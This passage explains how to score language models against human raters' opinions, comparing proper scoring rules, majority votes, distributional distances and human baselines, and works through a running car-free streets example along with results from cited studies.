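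Partial credit can reward a model for an opinion that nobody holds. For example, half of a population might answer 1 on a five-point scale and the other half 5. Quadratic weights give a model's answer a credit of 1 if it matches the rater's, 0.75 if it is two points away, and 0 if it is at the opposite end of the scale. A model that always answers 3 is two points away from everyone, so it scores 0.75. A model that answers 1 and 5 equally often, as the population does, scores 0.50 on average, because half the time its answer is at the opposite end from the rater's.

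The *ranked probability score* gives credit for near misses and is still strictly proper. For each cut-off on the scale, it compares the model's probability of an answer at or below the cut-off with 1 if the rater's answer was at or below it, and with 0 otherwise. It then averages the squared differences, so lower scores are better. In the polarized population, the copying model gets 0.25 and the model that always answers 3 gets 0.50.

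*Probable but Not Valid* used this score to test fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for every point of a rating scale. The test used 68 survey items that 100 Lithuanian employees had answered. All fourteen models predicted the employees' answers less well than a simple reference that used the answer frequencies of 163 other respondents as its prediction for everyone. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check, and their models still predicted individuals poorly under both distance-based and proper scores.

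### Averaging over items

A study's overall match score is usually the mean of the scores on its items. If some items have more raters than others, the researcher should average within each item first. Otherwise an item with 90 raters counts ten times as much as one with nine. Researchers should also compare models on the same items. A model that scores 0.75 on questions with broad agreement isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.58 on questions that split the public 60/40.

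More seriously, an average over items can hide people whom the model never matches. Suppose a second question asks whether the city should run more night buses, and 80% of adults would answer yes. A model that always answers yes scores 0.60 on the streets question and 0.80 on the bus question, for an average of 0.70. That is the highest average possible for a model that has no information about the individual raters.

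Suppose that the 20% who oppose the buses are people on the outskirts who also oppose car-free streets. The model's match score for this group is 0 on both questions, while for everyone else it averages 0.875. But the opponents of the buses could equally well all support car-free streets, and then the model would match every adult in the city on at least one question. The average is 0.70 in both cases and the splits on each question are the same, so any score that uses only those splits, including the quadratic score, is the same for both cities.

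To find such a group, the researcher must know which answers came from the same person. Resnick and colleagues' basic model treats each label as an anonymous draw, which discards this information, but their paper also discusses scoring subgroups separately. Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing whether a model preserves the correlations between raters' answers across items. The simplest step is to compute a match score for each rater across all items and look at the lowest scores as well as the mean.

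Another approach counts groups instead of people. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) scores a reply by the fraction of viewpoints it adequately represents. On a question about carbon emissions, o4-mini represented only the majority view in favour of regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority view that gave weight to the economy. A variant of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which again favours replies that represent the majority view.

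This check is still needed with a proper score or a small distance from the overall distribution. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the random draws from each question's overall distribution came very close to the human answers, even within each group. But the draws contained no information about how groups differ, and the correlation between their group differences and the real ones was practically zero. Ma and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B to fit group distributions. It came almost as close, with a divergence of 0.0075, but its correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.22 before training.

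## Majority-vote scores: agreement with the panel's most common answer

The *majority-vote score* measures how often a model gives the panel's most common answer. Researchers compute it in two ways. The *top-answer* version is 1 if the model's most common answer matches the panel's and 0 if it doesn't. On the car-free streets question, the model and the panel of nine both answer yes most often, so the score is 1. The *all-answers* version is the share of the model's answers that match the panel's most common answer. On this question, that share is 0.9. Researchers average the scores across items.

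Neither version depends on the size of the panel's majority, so a 5 to 4 split counts the same as a 9 to 0 split. The top-answer version doesn't depend on the size of the model's majority either, so a model that says yes in 51 of 100 runs gets the same score as one that always says yes.

Finding the model's top answer takes several runs. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 20 answers per item. With only one, the top-answer version becomes a noisy estimate of the all-answers version, because the 90/10 model will answer no, and score 0, one time in ten.

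In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "hard aggregation" for replacing a set of answers with the most common one. They describe it as the normal practice when researchers check whether a language model can stand in for human raters.

### Ties and pluralities

A panel with an even number of raters can tie. Four random adults from the 60/40 city will split 2 to 2 about 35% of the time. The researcher can drop tied items, but that removes the questions on which people disagree most. Tossing a coin or giving the model half a point keeps those items, and both methods give the same score on average. With a coin toss for ties, a panel of four picks the city's majority answer 64.8% of the time, the same as a panel of three, which is a good reason to use an odd number of raters.

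Large panels can tie as well. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, had 100 people read a short description of a scene and judge whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One description was of a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement was that the person was falling to safety. Fifty chose "definitely correct" and 50 chose "neither". The dataset lists "definitely correct" as the majority label, so a model that answered "neither" would get no credit for agreeing with half the raters.

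With three or more options, the most common answer may not be a majority. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five raters per item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. It counts agreement between two raters as a "plurality" and between three or four as a "majority". When two raters decide the label, a model can match it and still differ from most of the panel.

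On rating scales, researchers often use the median instead of the most common answer. If three raters give a 2 and three give a 3, the median is 2.5, which neither a person nor a model can choose. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found many such half-points in a dataset with six raters per item.

### How often a small panel picks the wrong majority

Suppose a share p of the population gives the more common answer to a yes/no question. The probability that a random panel of n raters, with n odd, has the same majority is the sum of

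C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. For three raters and a 60/40 split, all three say yes with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648. Other panels and splits give these probabilities, rounded to two decimals:

| Raters | 52/48 split | 60/40 split | 90/10 split |
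|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Three raters are usually enough to find the majority answer when 90% of people agree, but on a question that splits people 52/48, even a panel of 101 picks the minority answer about one time in three.

A model's majority-vote score therefore depends on the size of the panel. In the street example, the all-answers score is 0.9 if the panel's majority is yes and 0.1 if it is no. For the same model and city, the average score over random panels is 0.58 with one rater (the match score), 0.62 with three, 0.69 with nine and 0.88 with 101. Two studies with different numbers of raters could report very different scores for one model without either having made a mistake.

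Nie and colleagues tested small majorities on two widely used datasets, SNLI and MNLI, which had five labels per item. They collected 100 new labels for each item on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of these items in SNLI and 32% in MNLI, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets of about 10,000 items each. The true figures for the full sets may be higher, since the other items kept their old labels.

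Some of the changes were large. Three of the five original raters judged that a woman on a bench with headphones on was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither". Five random raters from a pool split 93 to 7 would produce the wrong majority about 3 times in 1,000, so a few such accidents are likely among thousands of items. But Nie and colleagues also screened and trained their raters, so some of the changes may be due to differences between the raters rather than chance.

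### Choosing between single raters and a majority

Resnick and colleagues propose two tests for deciding how to score a model. *Objectivity* holds if each item has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what raters think. *Equanimity* holds if an error does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. A missed tumour harms a patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, so equanimity holds for the patient. It may not hold for the hospital, which could face more legal trouble over a tumour that nearly every radiologist would have caught.

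The tests lead to one of two definitions of a model's value. Under the *subjective utility model*, each person benefits when the model's output matches their own judgment, and the model's value is the average benefit across the population. Under the *objective utility model*, its value depends only on whether it gives the correct answer, and disagreement between raters is noise. The recommendations are:

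| Does each item have a correct answer? | Are all errors equally harmful? | Can the researcher get the correct answers? | Score the model against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | – | One rater at a time |
| Yes | No | – | One rater at a time |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The correct answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | No choice has a sound theoretical basis |

The last column doesn't include majority votes. The recommendation for items with correct answers but unequal harms is the least secure. Scoring against single raters penalizes errors on clear cases more heavily, but so would many other rules. Resnick and colleagues call their choice pragmatic because researchers can measure it directly.

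Their proof that majority votes can bias the estimate needs only one example. Suppose that on every item 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no, and a model always answers yes. A random person agrees with the model 60% of the time, so its value under the subjective utility model is 0.60. Its expected score is 0.65 against majorities of three and 0.68 against majorities of five, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. Adding raters makes the estimate worse because the majority becomes more likely to be yes, and the majority vote leaves out the 40% who answer no.

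Majority votes can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 40% of people would answer yes on 60% of the items, and 90% would answer yes on the other 40%. Against single raters, a model that always answers yes scores

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60

and one that always answers no scores 0.40. A very large panel has a majority for no on the 60% of items where only 40% of people would say yes, so "always yes" now scores 0.40 and "always no" scores 0.60. With nine raters per item, "always yes" still leads by 0.56 to 0.44. The lead changes hands when the panel grows from 21 raters to 23.

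Even a panel of three can change which model scores higher. In the example from Resnick and colleagues' proof, 90% of raters say yes on 35% of the items and 30% say yes on the rest. A model that always says yes beats one that always says no by 0.51 to 0.49 when scored against single raters, but loses by 0.481 to 0.519 when scored against majorities of three.

"Always no" matches the majority on more items even though "always yes" agrees with more people, just as a party can narrowly win most districts and still lose the popular vote. If each item is a decision that affects everyone about equally, agreeing with more people seems like the better goal, but that is a utilitarian assumption that a platform could reasonably reject.

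Guerdan and colleagues proved a more general result. Unless one measure of agreement is an increasing function of another, the two will rank some models in opposite orders on some sets of human ratings. They then tested five commercial models on ratings of toxic comments. A rater who has to pick one option may choose "not toxic" but also find "toxic" reasonable. For example, if 40% of raters choose "toxic" and 30% of the others would accept it, then 58% find the label reasonable, but the majority vote is "not toxic".

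When Guerdan and colleagues assumed that three in ten raters would accept "toxic" in this way, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best top-answer score. But its decisions to allow or remove a comment matched the raters' decisions only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. When they assumed two in ten or fewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice. The data don't show which assumption is right, so the experiment shows that majority votes can select a much worse model, but not that they usually do.

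### When a majority vote makes sense

Some decisions follow the majority by rule. If the city held a referendum on car-free streets, yes would win whether it got 51% of the vote or 90%. A council that wanted to know the winner would care about the model's top answer, not its 90/10 split. But that answer should be compared with the majority of the whole electorate, and a panel of nine has a 27% chance of getting that majority wrong.

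Majority votes also remove careless errors. Suppose everyone thinks a comment breaks the rules, but one rater in ten clicks the wrong button. A model that flags the comment scores 0.90 against single raters and 0.999 against majorities of nine. This is a weakness of single-rater scoring, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes each label is the rater's true judgment. On divided questions, though, the majority vote can distort scores more than the errors do. With the same rate of misclicks, the city's 60/40 split would look like 58/42. The street model's score against single raters would fall from 0.58 to 0.56, while its all-answers score against majorities of nine would be about 0.65.

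The best-known argument for majorities is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns yes/no questions that have a correct answer. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the voters' errors are independent, larger groups are more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The 60/40 column of the table above also gives the chance of a correct majority when each rater is right 60% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, larger groups are less likely to have a correct majority, and nine raters have one only 27% of the time.

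The weak point is the assumption of independent errors, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Suppose a fifth of comments contain misleading slang, and raters are right 40% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 60%, but nine raters now have a correct majority on 72% of comments. As the panel grows, that figure levels off at about 80% instead of approaching 100%, because a large panel gets nearly all the slang comments wrong.

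Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two main assumptions are in tension. In the slang example, the raters' errors across all comments aren't independent, because the same comments mislead them all. Among the slang comments alone, the errors can be independent, but the raters are wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups are not infallible, but defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

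Independence matters for votes among models too. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared models with crowdworkers on labelling harmful social media posts about American elections. A majority vote of three models generally agreed better with the crowdworkers' majority than single models did, particularly when the three came from different model families. Running one model repeatedly helps less. When Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each MNLI item, the runs agreed almost perfectly (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a vote among them could correct few errors.

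None of this applies to the street question, which has no correct answer. For that question, a larger panel is only more likely to show which answer is more popular.

### No panel size guarantees the right ranking

Even when items have correct answers and every error is equally harmful, a majority vote can mislead, because the majority of a finite panel will sometimes be wrong and a perfect model will then disagree with it. In the noisiest case that Resnick and colleagues calculate, a model is right on 99% of items, while raters correctly identify 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. The model agrees with a single rater 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time, so a manager who required 90% agreement would reject an almost perfect model.

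The researcher can't correct the score using the raters' error rate alone. Suppose the labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect model would agree with them 90% of the time, but so would a model that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated all of the raters' mistakes and made an equal number of its own. To tell these models apart, the researcher needs the correct answers to some items, to check whether the model and the raters make the same mistakes.

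Larger panels can even rank two models worse than single raters do. Resnick and colleagues construct a case with three kinds of items:

| Share of raters who say yes | Correct answer | Share of items | Model A is right on | Model B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Yes | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | No | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 54% | Yes | 40% | 80% | 50% |

Model A is right more often than Model B overall, by 74% to 64%. It also agrees slightly more often with single raters, by 0.6152 to 0.6144, but Model B agrees more often with majorities of three, by 0.6331 to 0.6314. The lead changes because adding two raters raises the label's accuracy from 90% to 97% on the items where B is better, but only from 54% to 56% on the items where A is better. Being right on those items therefore still adds little to A's score.

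A large enough panel would rank the two models correctly, but the size needed depends on how closely the raters split, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. No finite size works in every case. The differences in this example are very small, and Resnick and colleagues say they don't know how often such reversals happen or how large they get. They also think the situation is rare, because when correct answers exist, a researcher can usually get some of them, for example from biopsies or fraud investigations. They advise doing so, even if only for a sample of items.

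### Scores by level of agreement

An average over all items combines clear cases with disputed ones, so several researchers have scored them separately. Nie and colleagues found that the best models of 2020 were nearly always right on items with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on items with low agreement. The gap exists partly because a label that half the raters reject is hard for anyone to predict.

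Elangovan and colleagues added a comparison with people, using *Krippendorff's alpha* to measure agreement. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. On one part of MNLI, the raters agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority answer agreed with the human majority at 0.72, which makes the model look as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five raters agreed, the model scored 0.83 and the raters, by definition, 1.00. On the most disputed 16%, the model scored 0.37 and the raters 0.04. So the model seemed to match people overall only because it seemed to beat them on the items they disagreed about.

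A coin toss can score higher than human raters in the same way. If two raters give different answers to a yes/no question, neither matches the other, but a coin toss always matches one of them.

He and colleagues tested how much of such a lead would survive a fairer comparison. The usual comparison favours the model in two ways. First, it compares the model with a pooled label but compares people with each other, and a pooled label is less noisy than one person's rating. Second, it selects disputed items by the raters' disagreement, so the human score on those items is bound to be low. To address the first problem, He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the remaining raters. To test the effect of selecting disputed items, they put a human rater in the model's place.

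They used 1,163 summaries of computer code with three raters each, 400 commit messages (the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code) with six raters, and 124 pieces of code with nine raters, who judged readability. In each case they took the model that had done best in the original study. For GPT-4's ratings of how well the commit messages explained the reason for a change, the alphas were:

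| Commit messages | GPT-4 with pooled label | Raters with each other | One rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six ratings equal (21%) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratings 1 point apart at most (29%) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ratings 2 or more points apart (50%) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Over all messages, GPT-4 seems to outscore the raters, 0.75 to 0.69, but a single rater scores slightly higher than GPT-4 when both are compared with a pooled label. On the most disputed messages, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06 and is no longer statistically significant.

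On the code summaries, the model still led under the fairer comparison. Where all three raters disagreed about whether a summary covered the right content, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 for both Java and Python programs. But when one human rater took the model's place and the other two determined which summaries counted as disputed, the human led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on those same summaries. An ordinary rater would also seem better than human raters by this measure, so the model's lead is not evidence that it judges disputed cases better than people do.

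Selecting unanimous items, by contrast, makes the model look worse than it is. The raters score perfectly on the unanimous commit messages by definition. When He and colleagues selected messages on which five raters agreed and tested the sixth, that rater scored 0.76 instead of 1.00 on the criterion of explaining the reason for a change. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, however, the same check cut Mistral Large's deficit on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, and the difference was no longer significant.

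Over all items, the models scored below the fairer human comparison in all three datasets, though the difference was not significant for readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older models.

Models do better on some other tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies under the same written rules. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. These were yes/no classifications, which may be easier to agree on than ratings of quality. The coders were also the three researchers themselves, so the result provides little evidence about how models compare with a broader public.

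Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the human coders, and that rewriting a vague set of rules increased agreement among the humans and between humans and models. For some disputed items, clarifying the question would therefore help more than adding raters. On the street question, some residents might answer no only because they think the closure would be permanent, when the city means only Sundays. A majority vote would count them as opponents however large the panel was.

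## Distances between whole distributions, and the human baseline

A majority-vote score can give full credit both to a model that says yes 60% of the time and to one that always says yes. To find out which one reproduces the city's 60/40 split, a researcher has to compare whole answer distributions. Distance measures do this with a number that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

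### Four distances

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares m_k and the raters' shares r_k:

TV = ½ Σ |m_k − r_k|

On the car-free streets question, the model answers yes 0.30 more often than people in the city do and no 0.30 less often, so the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. To match the city, 30 of every 100 model answers would have to change from yes to no. The model's distance from the panel of nine, which split 6 to 3, is 0.23.

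Some papers leave out the one half, so the example's 0.30 becomes 0.60 and the scale runs from 0 to 2. A published value above 1 must come from this version, but a value of 1 or less could come from either, so readers have to check the formula.

Total variation also assumes that each set of shares adds up to 1, which raw token probabilities don't do until the researcher rescales them. If a model gives every option almost no probability, the differences from the human shares add up to about 1, and total variation is half of that sum, or about 0.5. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a model that gave the options almost no probability couldn't score worse than 0.5, although it had hardly answered the questions. Counting the missing probability as an extra option, which no human chose, would put the distance close to 1.

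The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

KL = Σ r_k ln(r_k / m_k)

The divergence for the model and the city is 0.31, which is also the gap between the logarithmic scores of the 90/10 model (−0.98) and a model that copies the city (−0.67). It isn't symmetric, and swapping the model and the city gives 0.23. In the original order, the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that even one person chose. In the swapped order, it is infinite if the model gives any probability to an option that nobody on the panel chose. A panel of nine from a population split 90/10 has no votes for the rarer answer 39% of the time, so the swapped divergence is often infinite with small panels.

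The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint, which is 75/25 for the model and the city. Using the midpoint avoids infinite values. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which compares simulated respondents with an American election survey, uses it partly because finite samples often have no simulated answers for some options.

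The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, and papers use the abbreviation JSD for both. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the divergence, while Nie and colleagues report the distance. For the model and the city, the divergence is 0.09 and the distance is 0.30.

None of these measures accounts for the order of the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the public, though the first is closer on the scale.

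The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step counts as 1 unit of work. On a four-point scale, the first model's distance is 1 and the second's is 3. The distance equals the sum, over every cut-off on the scale, of the absolute difference between the two shares of answers at or below that cut-off. It works even when some options have no votes, but it assumes that all steps are equally large. For options with no natural order, such as bus, tram and bicycle, the result would depend on the order in which the researcher listed them.

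| Measure | Model to city | Model to panel | If an option gets no votes | Uses order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.23 | Finite | No |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.31 | 0.20 | Can be infinite | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.09 | 0.06 | Finite | No |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.25 | Finite | No |
| Wasserstein | 0.30 | 0.23 | Finite | Yes |

With only two options, the Wasserstein and total variation distances are always equal.

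### OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and their successors

Two datasets from 2023 made such distances the usual way of asking whose opinions a model resembles. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They compared nine models' letter probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Because most of the questions had ordered options, they used the Wasserstein distance, and turned it into a similarity score:

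similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. The overall score is the average over all questions. By this measure, most models were about as similar to the American public as Democrats and Republicans are to each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with people who called themselves very conservative.

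Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. For each country, they measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

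These scores look high even for poor matches. The 90/10 model scores 0.70 with the city on both measures. A model that answers the street question by tossing a fair coin scores 0.90 on the OpinionQA measure, because the city is almost evenly divided. All 45 OpinionQA scores for the nine models and five ideological groups lie between 0.66 and 0.82, so the differences between groups matter more than how high the scores are.

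But those differences can mislead too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the models' answers tended towards an equal share for every option. On average, the answers were no closer to the census figures than to an equal split.

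Suppose a model splits its answers equally between yes and no on every question. Its total variation distance is 0.10 from a group that splits 60/40 and 0.40 from one that splits 90/10, whatever the question is about. The first group looks better represented only because it is more divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explanation also fitted the surveys in earlier studies. Mongolia's apparent closeness to OLMo 3.1 has the same cause. Current chat models often concentrate on one answer, so they may not lean towards an equal split, but reporting the score of an equal-split model is still an easy safeguard.

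Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this safeguard into the score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(model, people) / TV(equal shares, people))

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does only as well as equal shares scores 0. For the street question, the equal-share model is 0.10 from the city and the 90/10 model is 0.30 away, so the 90/10 model would score −200. Because the formula would divide by zero when people split exactly evenly, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset rather than the distance for each question.

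SimBench combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. These models are now old, but SimBench's scale shows how weak they were, which a similarity score of 0.7 or 0.8 does not.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 pairs of models before and after instruction training. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered them on the most divided ones. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means all options are equally popular. The 60/40 street question is above that point, at 0.97. But the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters from the models without instruction training and asked the trained ones for percentages, so some of the difference may come from the change in method.

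No single measure has replaced the earlier two. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the Hellinger distance. The choice of measure can change how good a model looks. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models consistently scored closer to human security experts on 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence than on a score based on the chi-square statistic. The result also depends on whether we use the Jensen–Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. The street model's similarity to the city is 0.91 if we subtract the divergence from 1 and 0.70 if we subtract the distance.

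### Small panels make good models look worse

A model that matches the city's 60/40 split exactly has a total variation distance of 0 from the city. Its distance from a panel of nine is always above 0, because nine votes can't split 60/40. The distance is 0.07 from a panel that votes 6 to 3 for yes, 0.18 from one that votes 7 to 2 for yes, and 0.27 from one that votes 6 to 3 for no. The average over random panels of nine is 0.13.

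Adding more items doesn't remove this bias. One panel may have too many yeses and another too many noes, but both errors produce a positive distance, so they can't cancel. With a thousand such questions and nine raters on each, the copying model's average distance would be very close to 0.13.

The bias also depends on the model. The 90/10 model's average distance from a panel of nine is 0.302, almost the same as its true distance of 0.30. Its yes rate is higher than nearly every panel's, so the errors from panels with too many and too few yes votes cancel out. A small panel therefore makes the gap between the two models look like 0.17 instead of 0.30.

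With one rater per item, total variation is 1 minus the match score, so a model that always answers yes also scores better on it than one that copies the city's distribution of answers. Larger panels reduce this problem. With 100 raters, the copying model's average distance is about 0.04.

Small samples also distort comparisons between groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) points out that groups defined by several demographic traits usually have fewer respondents, which alone makes them look harder to simulate. It therefore calculates a *noise floor* for each group and question, which is the distance expected from a perfect simulator.

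Subtracting the floor can overcorrect. It gives the correct distance of 0 for the copying model (0.13 − 0.13), but 0.17 for the 90/10 model (0.30 − 0.13), whose true distance is 0.30. *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of image generators that subtracts such a floor, acknowledges that its score is "bias-reduced", not unbiased. For its more important claims, it adds a check that splits the sample. Applied to the street question, the check would use some of the raters to determine whether the model answers yes too often or too rarely, and the others to measure by how much. A copying model's measured distance then averages 0, because errors in the second group are as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For other models the average can still be too low, because the first group will sometimes get the direction wrong.

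### An exact correction for squared distance

The bias has an exact correction if we use squared differences instead of absolute ones. Write r̂_k for the share of a random panel of n raters that chose option k, and r_k for the population's share. The panel's share has a variance of r_k(1 − r_k)/n, so the expected squared difference for one option is

E(m_k − r̂_k)² = (m_k − r_k)² + r_k(1 − r_k)/n

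Adding up the options, the expected squared distance from the panel is too large by

(1 − Σ r_k²) / n

The population's shares are unknown, so we have to estimate this excess from the panel. A panel looks a little more united than its population, and the expected value of 1 − Σ r̂_k² is only (n − 1)/n times 1 − Σ r_k². Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up for that exactly. The corrected squared distance is

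D = Σ (m_k − r̂_k)² − (1 − Σ r̂_k²) / (n − 1)

The true squared distance between the 90/10 model and the city is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The uncorrected estimate averages 0.233 over random panels of nine, and the corrected estimate averages 0.18.

The corrected estimate from a single panel can still be far off. The 6 to 3 panel gives 0.109 before the correction, and subtracting (1 − 5/9)/8 = 0.056 leaves 0.053. A 7 to 2 panel gives −0.013 after the correction. Researchers should keep negative values when they average over items, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back.

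If the model's shares also come from a limited number of draws, they need the same correction. For nine yeses in ten draws, the correction subtracts a further (1 − 0.82)/9 = 0.02.

The correction for raters is the same for every model scored on the same panels, so it doesn't change the models' ranking. It matters for judging how far a model is from the population and for comparing studies with different numbers of raters. The correction for draws can change the ranking, because it is larger for models whose answers vary more.

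### What would a person score?

A distance or a match score is hard to interpret without knowing what human raters would score. The simplest human baseline is the probability that two different raters agree. The nine raters in the 6 to 3 panel form 36 pairs, of which 15 agree on yes and 3 agree on no, so the baseline is 18/36 = 0.50. In the city as a whole, it is 0.52.

The two raters must be different people. Drawing the second rater from the full panel would sometimes pair a person with themselves, which would raise the baseline from 0.50 to 0.56.

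The 90/10 model's match score of 0.58 beats this baseline, but only because the match score rewards giving the popular answer.

*Leave-one-out scoring*, which He and colleagues used, compares each rater with the rest of the panel. Each of the six who said yes agrees with five of the other eight, and each of the three who said no agrees with two. The average is again 0.50, so the baseline for match scores is the same as before. Leave-one-out scoring is more useful for scores that need a pooled label, such as a median or a majority vote, and it shows which raters differ most from the others.

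A single person makes a poor baseline for distances between distributions, because one answer has no spread. The total variation distance between each rater in the panel and the other eight averages 0.50, while the model's distance from all nine is only 0.23. By this baseline, the model would look far better than a human, even though it is far from the city's split.

*Split halves* are a fairer test of distance. The researcher divides the raters at random into two groups and measures the distance between them. When a panel of nine from the city is divided into groups of four and five, the groups are 0.27 apart on average. The model's distance of 0.23 is smaller, but this doesn't show that the model is closer to people than people are to one another, because the 0.27 contains noise from both groups, and each is about half the size of the panel that produced the 0.23.

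The comparison becomes fair when the model faces the same group as the humans do. Against random groups of five, the average distances are:

| Compared with five raters | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| A model that copies the city | 0.17 |
| Four other raters | 0.27 |
| The 90/10 model | 0.32 |

Four residents chosen at random would represent the city's split better than the 90/10 model does. Resnick and colleagues argue that a model and the humans it is compared with should be scored against the same raters, whichever scoring method is used.

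### Power curves and rater equivalence

A model's performance can also be expressed as the number of people it would take to equal it. Resnick and colleagues divide the raters into an *evaluation panel*, which supplies the answers used for scoring, and a *benchmark panel*, whose score is compared with the model's. They plot the average score of benchmark panels with one rater, two raters and so on, and call the graph a *power curve*. The model's *rater equivalence* is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

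Suppose a benchmark panel on the street question reports the shares of its own members' answers. Under the quadratic score, a panel of n people averages 0.52 − 0.48/n, which is 0.28 for two people and 0.36 for three. The 90/10 model scores 0.34. Linear interpolation makes that equivalent to 2.75 raters, so a panel of three on 75% of items and two on the rest would do as well as the model.

Rater equivalence depends heavily on the score. Under the match score, with a benchmark panel that reports its majority vote, the same model is equivalent to about 40 raters, because only a large panel has a yes majority as often as the model outputs yes. A model rated as equivalent to 40 people could therefore still get the city's split badly wrong.

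The comparison also depends on how the benchmark panel combines its answers. A one-rater panel that reports a 100% chance of yes is overconfident, and a weak benchmark makes the model look good. Resnick and colleagues propose the *Anonymous Bayesian Combiner*, which uses the labels on other items to predict the next rater's label. If other items with two positive labels and one negative received another positive label 90% of the time, it predicts a 90% chance that the next label will be positive. They prove that, given enough items, no other way of combining labels scores better under a proper scoring rule.

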